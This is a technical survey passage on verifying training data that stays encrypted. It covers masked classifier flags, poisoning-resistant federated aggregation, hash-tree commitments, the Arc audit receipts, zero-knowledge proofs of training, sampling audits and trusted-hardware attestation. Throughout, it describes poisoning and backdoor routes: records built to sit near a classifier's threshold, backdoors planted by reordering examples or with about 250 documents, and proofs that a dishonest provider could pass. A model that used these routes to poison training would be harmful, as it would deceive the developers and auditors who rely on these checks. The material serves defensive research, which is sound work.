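A classifier's flags can also change the training directly, without anyone decrypting them. Let f_i be 1 if the classifier flags record i and 0 if it doesn't, and let G_i be that record's gradient. The server multiplies each gradient by (1 − f_i) and updates the weights with

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ (1 − f_i)·G_i,

where η is the learning rate and n is the number of records in the batch. If three records have gradients of −2, 1 and 40, and the classifier flags the third, the sum is −1 instead of 39. The flagged record has no effect on the model, and neither the developer nor the data owner learns which one it was.

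The server can normally remove a record's influence on all the weights by setting the error in that record's prediction to zero, because training works backwards from this error. This takes one extra multiplication per prediction, and the server doesn't have to mask each weight's gradient separately.

Under CKKS, the flags are approximate. A flag of 0.98 leaves 2 per cent of the record's influence, and a record near the classifier's threshold may keep about half. This remaining influence is usually acceptable for low-quality data but less so for poisoned records, which an attacker can design to score near the threshold.

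Because nobody sees the flags, nobody notices the classifier's mistakes. For example, a classifier that mistook a dialect for abuse would remove most of the records from people who write in it. To check for this, the server can compute Σ f_i·g_i, the number of flagged records from a particular group, and the key holder can decrypt only that total.

Masking also leaves the record itself, such as an illegal image, on the server in encrypted form, and the developer can't report a match it doesn't know about.

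### Filtering poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious client can send the server a harmful update, and encryption alone doesn't protect against this. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting and drinking. They encrypted the largest numbers in each update under CKKS. When two of the six clients sent poisoned updates, accuracy fell to about 10–14 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

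Clipping each record's gradient and adding random noise kept accuracy at about 74 per cent under the same attack. Gül and colleagues leave filtering malicious updates to future work.

Most filters look for updates that point in an unusual direction. ShieldFL (Ma et al., 2022) compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. It finds the client update least similar to the previous round's average, treats it as the likely attack, and gives less weight to updates that resemble it. Two servers share the calculation, each holding half of the secret key. The first adds random noise to the encrypted updates, and the second decrypts the noisy versions and compares them.

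Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that this noise fails to hide the updates. To keep the comparison correct, the first server adds the same noise to a client's update and to the average. Suppose one number is 5 in the client's update and 3 in the average, and the noise is 90. The second server sees 95 and 93, and subtracts them to get the true difference, 2.

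The second server can do this for every client. Since the average is the same each time, it also learns how the clients' updates differ from each other. If it then obtains one update, perhaps from a client that cooperates with it, it can work out the rest.

Using different noise for the two updates would hide them but spoil the comparison. Wu and colleagues switched to CKKS, which lets the first server multiply the encrypted updates before adding any noise. The second server then sees only noisy products and returns their sum. This also cuts the rounds of communication from four to two. But the two servers must not collude, and a malicious one can falsify the result.

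Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses functional encryption, in which a special key lets the server decrypt the result of one agreed calculation but not the data behind it. The filter works as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its updated model and creates a key for comparing it with the current shared model.
2. For each layer, the server decrypts one number, which measures how far the client's weights extend in the direction of the shared model's.
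3. The server sorts the clients into clusters with similar numbers.
4. It drops the cluster whose members resemble each other least and averages the rest.

Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). In one MNIST attack, half of the clients labelled every 0 as a 4. When the clients' data differed most, SRFed still recognised 70 per cent of the zeros, while the other methods recognised almost none. The other methods' overall accuracy stayed above 80 per cent, so a routine test could have missed the attack. SRFed also did best on CIFAR-10, but when the clients' data differed most, its results worsened as the number of attackers increased.

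Training on MNIST with no attackers took 28.69 hours, compared with 67.71 hours for ShieldFL. Much of the speedup comes from letting the server see the comparison numbers. The server also tells every client which clients it has dropped, information that an encrypted mask would keep secret.

Lu's proof of robustness assumes that most clients are honest. As described, the filter also drops a cluster of clients in every round, even when there is no attacker. Those clients could be honest hospitals with unusual patients, whose data an auditor checking for representativeness would want to keep.

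These filters screen clients rather than individual records. They can limit the damage from a bad dataset but can't identify what is wrong with it. Lu tested wrong labels and random noise but not backdoors, which attackers can design to barely change an update.

### Whether the data owner sends the right thing

In many encrypted pipelines, the server never receives anything it could hash. In *PRICE* (2026), a system for classifying images under CKKS, the client extracts numerical features from each picture and encrypts only those. Felid's clients send embeddings of their text. The developer can search for banned files only if the data owner also computes and uploads the hashes.

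A dishonest owner could upload the hash of a holiday photo alongside the features of an illegal image. The search would find no match, and the model would still train on the illegal image. The developer would need proof that the hash and the features came from the same file.

Checks on the training ciphertexts don't have this weakness. An owner who changes an embedding to fool a classifier also changes what the model learns. The developer could also search for known material by running banned images through the same feature extractor and measuring their distance from each encrypted record. This similarity search would have the difficulties of setting a threshold under CKKS. An owner might still find small changes that fool the check but leave the record harmful, especially if the owner could study the classifier.

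How far the bias statistics can be trusted depends on which columns the server counts. If the model also trains on those encrypted columns, a false entry affects the training too. But if the owner sends a separate ethnicity column just for the audit, the owner can fill it with any values.

### False alarms nobody can review

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful records are rare. Suppose 100 of a dataset's one million records are harmful, and a classifier detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 99 harmful records and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged record in 100 is harmful.

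When the data is encrypted, reviewers can't look through the 10,098 flagged records and pick out the 99 unless the key holder decrypts them. The data owner could review the records itself, but it is the party under audit. Decrypting them for an outside auditor would expose nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged records.

Releasing only a summary doesn't solve the problem. If the summary says only whether the classifier flagged anything, the answer will be "yes" for practically any large dataset. The total number of flags is not much more useful. A clean dataset of this size would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and that number would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance, so a total of 10,098 is no evidence that the dataset isn't clean.

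Masking works much better. The server could exclude all 10,098 flagged records, about 1 per cent of the data, from training. This would remove 99 of the 100 bad records. That may be worthwhile for a developer that only wants a cleaner model, but it is useless to an authority that needs to know whether the data owner broke the law.

Hash matching can produce far fewer false alarms. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted messaging, gives three in 100 million as the lowest false-positive rate its authors know of for a perceptual hash. At that rate, a search of a million harmless images would most likely produce no false alarms. But at the PDQ threshold of 0.325, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, which would again produce 10,000 false alarms. Exact matching with a cryptographic hash practically never flags the wrong file, though anyone can evade it by changing a pixel.

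### Harms nobody has prepared for

Someone has to decide what to look for before the server can run a check. A hash list contains only known files, a classifier recognises only the categories it was trained on, and a count covers only the groups someone chose to include. A person reading the records might notice something unanticipated, such as an odd phrase repeated in hundreds of medical notes that could be a backdoor trigger.

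Once somebody knew about that phrase, the server could search its stored ciphertexts for it, if the key holder still had the key and agreed to decrypt the result. But the first clue would have to come from someone who could read the data, or from the behaviour of the finished model.

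## The view that cryptographic proofs can replace inspection

A data owner can pass an audit by showing the auditor clean records and training the model on others. Lycklama and colleagues point out that even an auditor whom everyone trusts with the data would have to follow the whole training process to rule this out. The switch could also be accidental, for example if a hospital submits a newer version of its database.

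On the third view, the data owner should commit to its dataset and prove facts about the committed records. This suits a party that holds the records in readable form. Extending it to a model trained on ciphertexts is much harder, because someone also has to prove what happened to the data after encryption.

### Committing to a dataset

A common way to commit to a whole dataset is a hash tree. The data owner hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left.

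Suppose four records have the hashes 12, 40, 77 and 5, and a toy rule combines two hashes a and b by keeping the last two digits of 3a + 7b:

- 12 and 40 give 316, so the owner keeps 16.
- 77 and 5 give 266, so it keeps 66.
- 16 and 66 give 510, so the root is 10.

The owner publishes the root before training. It can later show that the third record was in the dataset by revealing that record and the hashes 5 and 16. The auditor hashes the record to get 77, combines 77 with 5 to get 66, and combines 16 with 66 to get 10, which matches the root. If the owner had swapped in a record with the hash 78, the auditor would have got 31 instead of 10.

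With two-digit hashes, anyone could quickly find a substitute record that also leads to 10. Real hashes are usually 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to find such a substitute for a sound hash function. Even in a dataset of a million records, the proof for one record needs only 20 other hashes.

The owner should add a random number to each record before hashing it. In the example, the auditor learned that another record has the hash 5. Without the random number, the auditor could hash a file it suspected was in the dataset and check whether the result was 5.

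### Receipts for training and prediction

Lycklama and colleagues built a system called Arc that uses commitments to connect a model's training data, the model itself and each of its predictions. In its fully private form, it works as follows:

1. Each data owner commits to its records and splits them into random-looking shares. It sends the shares to several computers, which check them against the commitment and train the model by secure multiparty computation.
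2. The computers commit to the finished model and to the random numbers they used in training, then sign the full list of commitments. Each data owner confirms that its own commitment is on the list and signs too. The commitments and signatures make up a training receipt, which goes to the model's owner.
3. When a client asks for a prediction, the computers add commitments to the client's input and to the answer. The client keeps this longer receipt.
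4. If the client later questions the prediction, it submits the receipt and asks for an audit. The model's owner and the data owners submit the model and the records again, in shares. The computers check everything against the receipt, run the audit, and show the client the result.

The receipt covers the random numbers because they can determine the order of the training examples. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering the examples.

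Arc accepts audit requests only for predictions the model has made, so nobody can probe the records with invented predictions. A regulator interested in the training data would first have to obtain a prediction like any other client.

Two earlier systems, Holmes and Cerebro, are more limited. Holmes uses zero-knowledge proofs to test the distribution of the data before joint training, but an auditor can't return to the data afterwards. Cerebro allows later audits by checking resubmitted data against earlier commitments, but it can audit only one party's dataset at a time, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether the combined records of ten hospitals are representative. Lycklama and colleagues also note that neither system covers the model or its predictions.

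### Checking the data against the commitment

Arc uses a polynomial to check resubmitted records, because hashing them again inside the multiparty computation would be slow. Hashing consists largely of operations that require the computers to exchange messages.

Suppose a data owner's records are the numbers 3, 5 and 2. It treats them as the polynomial

g(X) = 3X + 5X² + 2X³

and commits to that with a method called KZG. A KZG commitment is one short value however long the polynomial is, and it lets the owner prove what the polynomial equals at any single point.

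In an audit, the computers pick a random point, say 10, and calculate the polynomial's value there from the shares they hold. If the arithmetic keeps remainders after division by 101, g(10) = 2530 becomes 5. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial also equals 5 at that point. If the owner had submitted 3, 5 and 4 this time, the computers would have got 86, and the owner could not have produced a matching proof.

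Two different lists of three numbers can agree at no more than 3 of the 101 possible points, so a cheat would go undetected at most about 3 per cent of the time. Arc's modulus has 76 digits instead of three, which makes the chance negligible even for huge datasets. The check takes little work because each computer can multiply its own shares by powers of 10 and add them up without contacting the others. The value at a point would reveal a little about the records, so the owner first adds a random number to it and commits to that number as well.

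KZG has two weaknesses that matter for records kept for years. Its public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could match an old commitment to different records. A large quantum computer could recover the number from the parameters.

### Dishonest participants

Arc's security proof covers participants who break the rules in any way, a much stronger guarantee than most encrypted training systems offer. Each joint computation needs at least one honest computer. The faster protocols that Lycklama and colleagues tested use three computers and need two to be honest.

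During an audit, the computers can identify anyone who submits the wrong records or breaks off the process. Protocols that can do this are slow, so Arc starts with a faster one that stops when somebody cheats but doesn't identify the cheater. If it stops, the computers repeat the audit with the slower protocol. Because of the commitments, everyone has to use the same inputs the second time.

Arc also allows a single organisation to train the model on readable data. With no independent computer to confirm the training, the organisation has to supply a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the model as stated.

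### What Arc can audit, and at what cost

All of Arc's current audits start from a single prediction. Some check whether small random changes to the input would alter the model's answer, whether the model treats similar people alike, and which features of the input mattered most. Two others trace the prediction back to the training data.

The first of these finds the records that contributed most to the prediction. It compares the model's internal representations of the input and of every training record, then divides the credit among the records according to how close they are to the input. The second finds the responsible data owner by making the model partly forget one owner's data and checking whether the suspicious prediction becomes weaker.

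These two audits could help with poisoning. If a model misread every scan that carried a certain mark, the audits might lead investigators to whoever planted the examples, but only after somebody noticed the misreadings. Lycklama and colleagues have not included a search for illegal files or a count of the people in each group, although Arc's design allows for further functions.

The table shows how much time the receipts add to training when the computers are honest-but-curious and share a fast local network. SHA-3 is a standard hash function. Pedersen commitments, which Cerebro uses, commit to every number separately. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the larger figures.

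| Model | Parameters | Training alone | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Digit recogniser | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Image classifier | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

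A client's receipt takes up 720 bytes in Arc, whatever the size of the model. With Pedersen commitments, the receipt for the BERT model would take up 11 gigabytes. But producing the receipt for a prediction in Arc takes at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, though still only seconds or minutes.

Arc's receipts therefore add little overhead to the private training they accompany. That training is very slow. For the BERT model, one pass through 2,500 examples took 5.4 days.

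Lycklama and colleagues' design allows homomorphic training, but their experiments and Arc's audits use only multiparty computation. A data owner that had encrypted its records under CKKS would have to return to the unencrypted originals and split them into shares for the audit.

### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof of training does without the independent computers. The party that trained the model publishes one commitment to the dataset and another to the model. According to Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, it then proves that it knows a dataset D and a model M such that

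- the first commitment is to D,
- the second commitment is to M, and
- M = Train(D), where Train is a public training program.

The verifier learns neither D nor M. Garg, Goel and colleagues built such a proof in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and others have since built them for small neural networks.

ZkAudit, a 2024 protocol by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, adds a second stage. The model provider first publishes the two commitments and the proof of training. An auditor can decide after training what to ask about the data, such as whether they include a certain copyrighted work. The provider then works out the answer privately and returns it with another proof, tied to the same commitments.

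Melissaris and colleagues' own system covers XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is popular for tables of financial and medical data. The prover starts from the finished trees and proves that each split and output value is the one XGBoost would have chosen, because repeating the whole training run inside a proof would take far too long. It can check the trees in parallel, although XGBoost must build them one after another.

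Melissaris and colleagues also found that earlier proofs could accept a false result. Proof systems commonly keep only remainders after division by a large number, which a dishonest prover can exploit. Suppose the number is 101 and the prover must show that it correctly divided 7 by 2. The verifier multiplies the claimed answer by 2 and checks that the result is 7. The prover can claim 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. ZKBoost prevents this by also proving that every number stays within a permitted range. The problem isn't specific to decision trees, so an auditor would need to know whether a proof system includes range checks.

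Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that a fine-tuned language model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. They keep the proof manageable by training only small LoRA matrices, as Rho and colleagues do in encrypted training.

Each entry in the hash tree covers a training example, its source, its licence and the software that prepared it. The trainer also publishes a policy, which can set limits on the data. In one test, the policy capped medical texts at 5 per cent of each pass through the data. The auditor confirmed in less than a fifth of a second that the trainer had kept to the limit, without seeing any of the texts.

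Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. For texts of 2,048 tokens, a server with several high-end graphics processors took 16.8 seconds to prove one training step using the smaller matrices and 31.2 seconds using larger ones. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take the server about 47 hours. Doubling the text length more than doubled the proving time per step.

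Akgül and colleagues also simulated federated learning with 200 clients, each of which proved its own training steps. A server that verified only 10 per cent of the clients' steps in each round had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting forbidden records or altered training settings within two rounds.

### Leaving out the training steps

Proving every training step takes so much computation that some researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that wants to show a customer that its training data contain, for example, the right share of women.

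Of their methods, the one that needs the least computation checks the trained model without using the company's data. The customer trains a thousand small models on data with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the weights in a model's first layer. The company hands over its model, and the customer runs the classifier on it. This worked perfectly for census data that contained only women or only men. But when the required share was between 40 and 60 per cent, the test accepted only 13 per cent of the models that met the requirement, with false acceptances limited to 5 per cent. Bias audits are most likely to check for shares in this range.

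Their more reliable method splits the data between two servers that must not collude. The servers count the women and then train the model themselves, so an auditor can be sure the model came from the same data. They exchanged about 10 megabytes for the count, but between 229 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes to train very small networks, which took 18 to 35 minutes. Almost all the communication is therefore needed to connect the data to the model. Duddu and colleagues suggest trying the less computationally demanding test first and using the servers only for spot checks or for companies that dispute a rejection.

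Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid the training steps in a different way. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of each approved dataset. A provider fine-tunes a model on one of these datasets and attaches a proof to every answer the model gives. The proof shows that

- the authority signed the description,
- the committed weight changes are the difference between the fine-tuned model and the starting model, and
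- the provider correctly combined those changes with a random-looking list of numbers derived from its commitments.

None of these facts depends on how the weights changed. In the system as described, a provider could obtain an approved dataset, fine-tune the model on a different one, and still pass every check. Under Namazi and colleagues' definition of security, a proof is a forgery only if it relies on a description that the authority never signed. They suggest combining their system with a proof of training, which would close this gap but bring back the overhead they set out to avoid.

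The table compares the four systems. In each of them, the party that makes the claim has the training data in readable form.

| System | What it shows | Model tested | Time | Who holds readable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKBoost (Melissaris and colleagues) | XGBoost produced this model from the committed data | Sets of decision trees | 3 to 6 times as fast as an earlier system on a simpler kind of tree model | The prover |
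| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | The declared program produced this model from the committed data, within the policy's limits | Language model with small LoRA matrices | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step | The trainer |
| Two-server method (Duddu and colleagues) | The data have the required share of a group, and the model came from them | Three-layer networks | 18 to 35 minutes for training | The company; each server has only shares |
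| ZKPROV (Namazi and colleagues) | The provider has a signed dataset description and committed weight changes | Llama model with 8 billion weights | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in one set of results, 122 seconds in another | The authority and the provider |

### Proofs by the data owner

A developer who has only ciphertexts can't produce any of these proofs, but the data owner can prove facts about its own records. For example, the owner could prove that women make up between 48 and 52 per cent of the dataset, or that no record's hash is on a public list of banned hashes.

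This has some advantages over running the same checks on ciphertexts. The data owner works with exact values, so the checks stay reliable near a threshold. Nobody has to decrypt a result for the developer either, which rules out attacks that recover a secret key from decrypted results.

Proofs about large classifiers are still slow. Namazi and colleagues list a time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, a system that proves what a large language model produced from a given input. At that speed, a data owner who used such a model to screen a million texts and proved each result would need almost 20 years on one machine. A smaller classifier would be much faster but would miss more.

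### Connecting the proofs to encrypted training

A proof about committed records does not by itself establish anything about a model that the developer trained on ciphertexts. The parties also have to prove that the ciphertexts contain the committed records, that the server trained on those ciphertexts as agreed, and that the key holder decrypted the resulting model correctly.

The data owner can prove the first of these because it knows every input to the encryption. In the earlier CKKS example, it encrypted 1.5 with the key 7 and got the pair (80,090,020, 31,415,926), which decrypts to 1502 before division by 1000. It would prove that this pair encrypts, under its published key, a number in its hash tree.

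The proof must also show that the encryption error is small. Otherwise the owner could claim that the pair contains 3.0 with an error of −1498, since 3000 − 1498 is also 1502. An owner who encrypts embeddings instead of text, as Felid's clients do, must also prove that the embeddings were computed from the committed text.

The developer is well placed to prove that training ran correctly, because it has all the ciphertexts involved and only has to show that certain operations on one set produced another. Such a proof would stop the developer from adding data of its own. Without it, a dishonest developer could encrypt poisoned records with the public key and add them to the training set, and the data owner would see only an encrypted model at the end.

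The same kind of proof would protect parties that share a key, since they could check that a ciphertext contains the agreed verdict before helping to decrypt it.

Cryptographers call this verifiable homomorphic computation, and the main obstacle is how long the proofs take. In 2024, Thibault and Walter needed just under 20 minutes on a large cloud machine to prove that a server had correctly bootstrapped a single TFHE ciphertext. Felid bootstraps 919 times for each batch of 16 texts. At that rate, the proofs for one batch would take nearly 13 days, while Felid trains on it in 11 minutes. The actual time would be longer, because a CKKS bootstrap refreshes thousands of numbers at once and is a much larger calculation than a TFHE bootstrap. Provers would have to become thousands of times faster than in 2024 to keep pace with encrypted training.

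Repeating some of the work can also catch a dishonest server, and it takes less computation than a cryptographic proof. Jia and colleagues divide a training run into short stretches, have several cloud companies repeat a random selection of them, and compare the resulting models. When half the companies tried to plant backdoors, this method identified 99.6 per cent of the dishonest ones. It assumes that the companies don't collude and that some are honest.

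Jia and colleagues worked with readable data, but the idea seems well suited to ciphertexts, because a data owner can send the same ciphertexts to several companies without revealing its records. The results should also be easier to compare, since repeated homomorphic computations should give identical ciphertexts. Ordinary training runs differ slightly by chance, so Jia and colleagues need statistics to spot a suspicious difference. However, every repetition adds to an already large computing bill, and trusted hardware can certify much more cheaply which program ran.

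The last proof concerns decryption. A data owner that holds the key could decrypt the trained model, find something embarrassing in it, and release a different one. The owner would have to prove that the model it releases is the one in the final ciphertext.

A data owner could avoid all three proofs by doing the training itself, on readable data, and proving that it did so. But an owner with the computing power and expertise to do that would have little need for the developer.

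### Valid proofs about bad data

A commitment fixes the contents of a dataset but doesn't show that they are true. If a hospital labels a healthy scan as cancerous and then commits to its dataset, the commitment is still valid, and so is any proof that a model was trained on that dataset. Allen and colleagues make the same point about programs that fetch data from the web. Cryptography can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular site, but not that the report is true. They add that a trustworthy source is often good evidence that the data are accurate.

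Provenance labels have the same weakness. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the hash tree makes later changes to an example's licence detectable, but it doesn't show whether the licence was genuine to begin with. Namazi and colleagues rely on the authority's signature and assume that the authority is honest. This may be reasonable when the authority is independent of the data's suppliers. In their system, though, the authority owns the datasets, so in an audit of a hospital's records, the hospital would be certifying its own data.

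Proofs of fine-tuning also cover only part of a model's history. Akgül and colleagues' proof starts from a public model and shows which examples changed it. It does not cover anything harmful that the public model learned from earlier training data.

Finally, each proof establishes only one precisely stated claim. Arc runs only the audit functions that the parties have approved, and a trainer's policy limits only the categories that somebody has labeled. The parties can request proofs of other claims later, as ZkAudit allows, but only if the data owner has kept the records and agrees to cooperate.

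## The view that data should be inspected before encryption or inside trusted hardware

The fourth view is that somebody accountable, not necessarily the developer, should read the records. The data owner could read them before encryption. An outside auditor could decrypt a sample, or a public authority could hold part of the key. A program could also read all the records inside trusted hardware and release only its findings.

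### Inspection by the data owner

The simplest option is for the data owner to inspect its records, sign a statement of what it found, and then encrypt the records. Nobody new sees the data, and the owner can use any method, including the judgement of people who know the records well. Hospital staff would notice scans from a machine the hospital has never owned, and bank staff may know that a batch of loans went bad because of a clerical error.

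The developer has to trust the owner to be honest and careful. Many dataset providers publish datasheets, which describe how they collected and labelled the data and which groups of people it covers. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) points out that readers have to take the provider's word for this. A signature helps the developer hold the owner to its statement, for example in a lawsuit, but an owner can still sign a false statement.

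The statement should include a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, so that the owner can't inspect one version and encrypt another. Even then, the arrangement fails if the owner is careless or planted the bad records itself. A data broker that collected millions of images from the web may know little about them and may prefer not to look. In a hospital, the employee who signs the statement could be the one who poisoned the records.

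Pooling data creates another gap, because each owner can read only its own part. Lycklama and colleagues give the example of banks that want to train a shared credit-risk model without revealing customer or commercial information, but must by law keep the model auditable. Suppose one bank records a default after 90 days without payment and another after 180. Both could truthfully certify their labels as correct, but the combined labels would be inconsistent.

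### Opening a random sample

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the owner's statement can ask to read some of the records. If a share p of the records is bad and the auditor opens n of them at random, the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of opening at least one bad record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Sampling works well for common problems. If 1 per cent of the scans in a dataset have the wrong label, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

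Rare problems are much harder to find. In experiments with language models, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 bad ones, p is 0.000025, and a sample of 10,000 has a 22 per cent chance of including at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

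A clean sample also gives little reassurance. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with 10,000 random documents, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 bad ones, which is twelve times the number the attacker in this example used.

The formula gives the chance of opening a bad document, but the auditor also has to recognise it. A sample of 120,000 would include three of the 250 bad documents on average, and these are easy to overlook among so many. An auditor who recognises only half of the bad documents would have to open 240,000 for the same chance of success.

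An encrypted classifier could make sampling far more efficient. In the earlier example, about one flagged record in 100 was harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole dataset. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful record, an auditor would have to open about 30,000 records sampled from the whole dataset, but only about 300 sampled from the flagged records. The key holder would first have to decrypt a flag for every record, and should send the flags only to the auditor, because a dishonest developer could use that many decrypted flags to recover the key.

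The owner must upload all its ciphertexts before the auditor picks the sample. Otherwise, the owner could clean up only the records the auditor will read. The owner must also prove that each record it shows the auditor is the one it encrypted. One way is to hand over the record with the random numbers used to encrypt it. The auditor checks that these numbers are within the permitted range, then encrypts the record again with the public key, which should produce the same ciphertext. This requires no decryption, so it doesn't put the secret key at risk. But in a system like Felid, where each ciphertext contains parts of 16 texts, opening one text this way would expose the other 15.

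The people whose records are in the sample have to trust the auditor. A sample of 120,000 documents is 1.2 per cent of the dataset. The legal limits on reading personal data and abuse images also apply here.

### Giving an authority part of the key

A data owner can refuse to decrypt a record, and most of the checks and proofs described so far also depend on its cooperation. Splitting the decryption key can remove this veto. Suppose the data owner, a regulator and an independent trustee each hold one share of the key, and any two shares are enough to decrypt. The parties agree in advance on the grounds for decrypting records, such as a court order or evidence that the trained model has a backdoor. If the owner refuses, goes bankrupt or loses its share, the regulator and the trustee can still decrypt the records.

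This would also help a developer that has to give European authorities access to training data it can't read. In the meantime, neither the regulator nor the trustee can read anything alone. The arrangement requires a quorum that doesn't include the owner, which Kanpak and colleagues' implementation doesn't allow.

The main objection is that a group able to open the records without the owner's consent can also open them without the owner's knowledge. A contract can limit the grounds for opening them, but any two shares can decrypt the records with or without a court order. A thief who stole two shares could read everything. A future government that widened the grounds could too, possibly including records that patients provided years earlier under stricter rules.

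In 1993, the US government proposed a similar arrangement with the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and combined the halves for authorised wiretaps. Privacy groups and cryptographers objected to the government's standing ability to decrypt calls, few customers bought the device, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

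Some safeguards would reduce the risk. The parties could place the shares in different countries, publish a log of every decryption, and destroy the shares after a fixed period. They could also record a hash of every ciphertext at upload, so that a trustee could check that a request concerned the record named in the court order. Kanpak and colleagues identified the problem that shareholders can't tell what they are decrypting. The hashes avoid part of this problem because an uploaded record doesn't change the way a computed result does. But none of these measures stops two dishonest shareholders from secretly combining their shares.

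The split key helps more with a foreign data broker, which might ignore a regulator's order or disappear, than with a local hospital. A regulator can already order the hospital to produce its records and punish it if it refuses. In both cases, everyone whose records are in the dataset bears the risk of misuse, even if there is never an investigation.

### How a program can read the data when its operator can't

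Trusted hardware lets a program examine every record without any person reading it. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the ordinary memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so the machine's operator cannot read it but can still switch the program off.

The data owner must be sure that it is sending its records to such a machine, and that the machine is running the right program. It does this by remote attestation. The main steps, based on descriptions by France's cybersecurity agency in ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) and by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, are as follows:

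1. The parties agree on an audit program and compute its hash.
2. The operator loads the program into the protected part of the machine, and the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a new key pair. The processor produces a report with the program's hash, the processor's model and firmware version, the new public key, and a random number chosen by the data owner. It signs the report with a secret key that stays inside the hardware and that the manufacturer has certified.
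4. The data owner checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and compares the hash with the agreed one.
5. If everything matches, the data owner encrypts its records with the program's public key and uploads them. This is ordinary encryption, so the program can decrypt the records and work on them at nearly full speed.
6. The program runs the audit and releases the verdict. The processor signs a second report containing hashes of the dataset, the program and the verdict.

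The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to one running program, so only that program can decrypt the upload.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes the machine that supplies evidence, the verifier that assesses it, and the party that relies on the result. In one of its examples, a healthcare system sends patient records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state. In a dataset audit, the developer and the regulator would rely on the verifier's result, and neither would need to see the records.

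The parties still have to read the audit program's code carefully. A program could be written to hide patient data in its verdict, and attestation would correctly confirm that this program ran. Attestation also can't establish where the records came from, so Duddu and colleagues combine it with certificates from outside bodies that vouch for the data's origin.

### Published systems and their overheads

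PAL*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, comes closest to a full audit of training data. It runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and can attest to a dataset's statistics, how the data was cleaned, and the training of a model on it.

Large datasets often don't fit into protected memory, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. A dishonest operator could replace some records between the audit and the training. To detect this, PAL*M hashes each record as the program reads it, multiplies the hashes, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. For example, if the prime is 101 and three records have the hashes 12, 40 and 77, the result is 95 regardless of the order in which the program reads them. If the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash is 78, the result is 70. Each hash also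 covers the record's position in the dataset, so the operator can't swap records unnoticed.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the overhead of the protection itself on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 processors. The table shows both sets of results. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared against a machine that already had the protection switched on, so their figures cover only the additional hashing and attestation.

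| Task | Baseline | With protection or attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 401.60 minutes | 401.65 minutes | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 minutes | 425.03 minutes | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
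| Computing dataset statistics, data in protected memory | 339.09 minutes | 339.16 minutes | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
| Computing dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 minutes | 576.97 minutes | Chantasantitam and colleagues |

The protection made training 13 per cent slower with 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent slower with 8-bit numbers. All of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between the graphics processors. Running a finished model took 1 to 3 per cent longer on well-configured software, but badly configured software could add 30 to 40 per cent.

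Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai. They tested speed but not security, and they used a single server. Large training runs use many servers, and the protection blocks the fast direct connection between graphics processors in different machines, so the slowdown could be greater in those runs.

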